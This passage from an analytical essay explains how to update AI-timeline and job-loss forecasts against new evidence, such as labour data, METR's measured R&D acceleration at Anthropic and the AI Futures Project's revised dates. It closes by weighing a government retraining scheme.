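Soon after the window opened, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that the company saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Lichtenberg (2026) reports McCrory's evidence from that July in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why…*. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Anthropic's model Claude. But hiring of young workers in those jobs, the group Amodei was most worried about, had softened over the past year. McCrory didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later.

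These data say very little about a forecast whose window had been open for about a month. Suppose a listener gave Amodei's prediction a 50% chance of coming true, spread evenly over the four years. If McCrory is right and nothing has happened by July 2027, 14 of the 48 months will have passed, and the listener's credence should fall to 41%. By May 2029 it should be down to 20%. (Unemployment would probably take months to climb that far, so a quiet labour market is slightly stronger evidence than this calculation allows.)

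The listener could also decide that Amodei was right except that AI is spreading at half the pace he expected. One to five years then becomes two to ten, and the window runs from May 2027 to May 2035. If nothing had happened by July 2027, that would be almost no evidence against this version. Pace corrections are risky in general, because a person who doubles the remaining time whenever nothing happens will never find out that the forecast was wrong. To avoid this, the listener has to fix the corrected dates in advance and accept the result.

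Amodei's account has changed in ways that a flat percentage discount doesn't capture. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called AI a general substitute for human labour. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he turned instead to the Jevons paradox at a briefing in May 2026. William Stanley Jevons noticed in the nineteenth century that people burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. Similarly, if AI does 90% of a job, people may do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. The following month, Amodei warned again that large, lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

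Amodei also pointed out in May that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could strain the economy more than usual. The Jevons effect takes time, since customers have to find new uses for cheaper work and employers have to hire for them. If AI spreads half as fast, workers and employers have twice as long to adjust, and fewer people may lose their jobs. A forecast that put the job losses too early would then also overstate them, so the listener should expect them to be both later and fewer.

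### Progress that speeds up

A pace correction measured in one year stays right only if the forecast and the world keep accelerating at the same rate. Kokotajlo's simplest calculation from August 2026 shows how much this condition matters. It starts from an estimate that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their speed without AI. It assumes that this gain doubles every five months and that the automated coder arrives when AI makes programmers 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

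| What the calculation assumes | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| Gain of 1 today, doubling every five months | May 2028 |
| Gain of 0.5 today, doubling every five months | October 2028 |
| Gain of 0.04 today, doubling every five months | April 2030 |
| Gain of 1 today, doubling every ten months | early 2030 |

If AI helps half as much today as Kokotajlo estimates, the date slips by one doubling, or five months, but if the gain doubles half as often as Kokotajlo estimates, the wait is twice as long. Kokotajlo treats a gain of 0.04, which comes from a METR experiment, as roughly the lowest believable figure. Overestimating today's gain by a factor of 25 would delay the date only slightly more than overestimating its growth rate by a factor of two. So a listener who learns that AI is helping half as much as an expert said should expect a short fixed delay, as long as the growth rate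 holds.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provided new evidence about growth. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate on the main benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

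Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%. The speed-up put AI's contribution five months ahead of the project's scenario. Nineteen months after the scenario was published, it had reached the level predicted for month 24, which is 126% of the predicted pace.

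The measured pace was about 65% in February, 70–90% in August and 126% in November. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the first two average many kinds of prediction and the last covers only AI's effect on its own development. But that effect had lagged the other measures in August, and the later part of the story depends on it. Someone who adopted 65% in February as a permanent correction would still expect superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and colleagues now think an AI that can replace human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They see a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

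Their method for getting some of these dates deserves caution. They took the thousands of possible futures their model generates, threw out those that didn't match METR's estimate, and found that the researcher-replacing AI arrived by February 2027 in half of the rest. This applies Bayes' rule to the model, but when a model gives something a chance of under 4% and it happens, that is also evidence against the model, and the remaining futures are its most extreme ones. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw but couldn't settle on one. Most of the simple extrapolations they tried without the full model gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

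METR's estimate is uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and including other companies' models lowers the index result to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to progress accelerating further over the next year. If AI is causing most of the speed-up and keeps improving, even a corrected pace of 2 will soon be too low.

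An acceleration can also be temporary. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict the company's own code after pretraining alone. The prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The online commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that the likeliest explanation is that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger models successfully, and that two years of ordinary human research took effect at once when it fixed the problem.

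If gw is right, the jump is a one-off that should bring the expert's dates forward by a fixed amount and leave the pace afterwards much as it was, whereas if AI is doing the work, the pace has changed. The size of the jump doesn't show which explanation is right. Nine months at the new rate yield as much improvement as about five years at the old one, which is more than a two-year backlog would explain, but gw thinks OpenAI also had spare computing power to use up. The next year of data should help, because progress should slow again if it came from a backlog.

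AI also progresses faster on some kinds of work than on others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published two weeks after its report on Anthropic, presents newer tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI was still improving exponentially on some tasks but was weaker on those that need judgement. When METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. A listener who believes that a catastrophe requires AI with good judgement might therefore move an expert's dates for coding earlier and leave the date for catastrophe unchanged.

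In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a researcher-replacing AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. When something grows exponentially, small differences in acceleration become large differences in timing. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback.

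The retraining scheme fails half of this test. A government that gives even odds to the expert's curve and to the same curve at half the pace should give the scheme about a 48% chance of being ready in time, and the one-year measure about a 91% chance. If the two measures help in different ways, the government may have good reason to begin both at once, since the one-year measure would cover the years before the scheme is ready.
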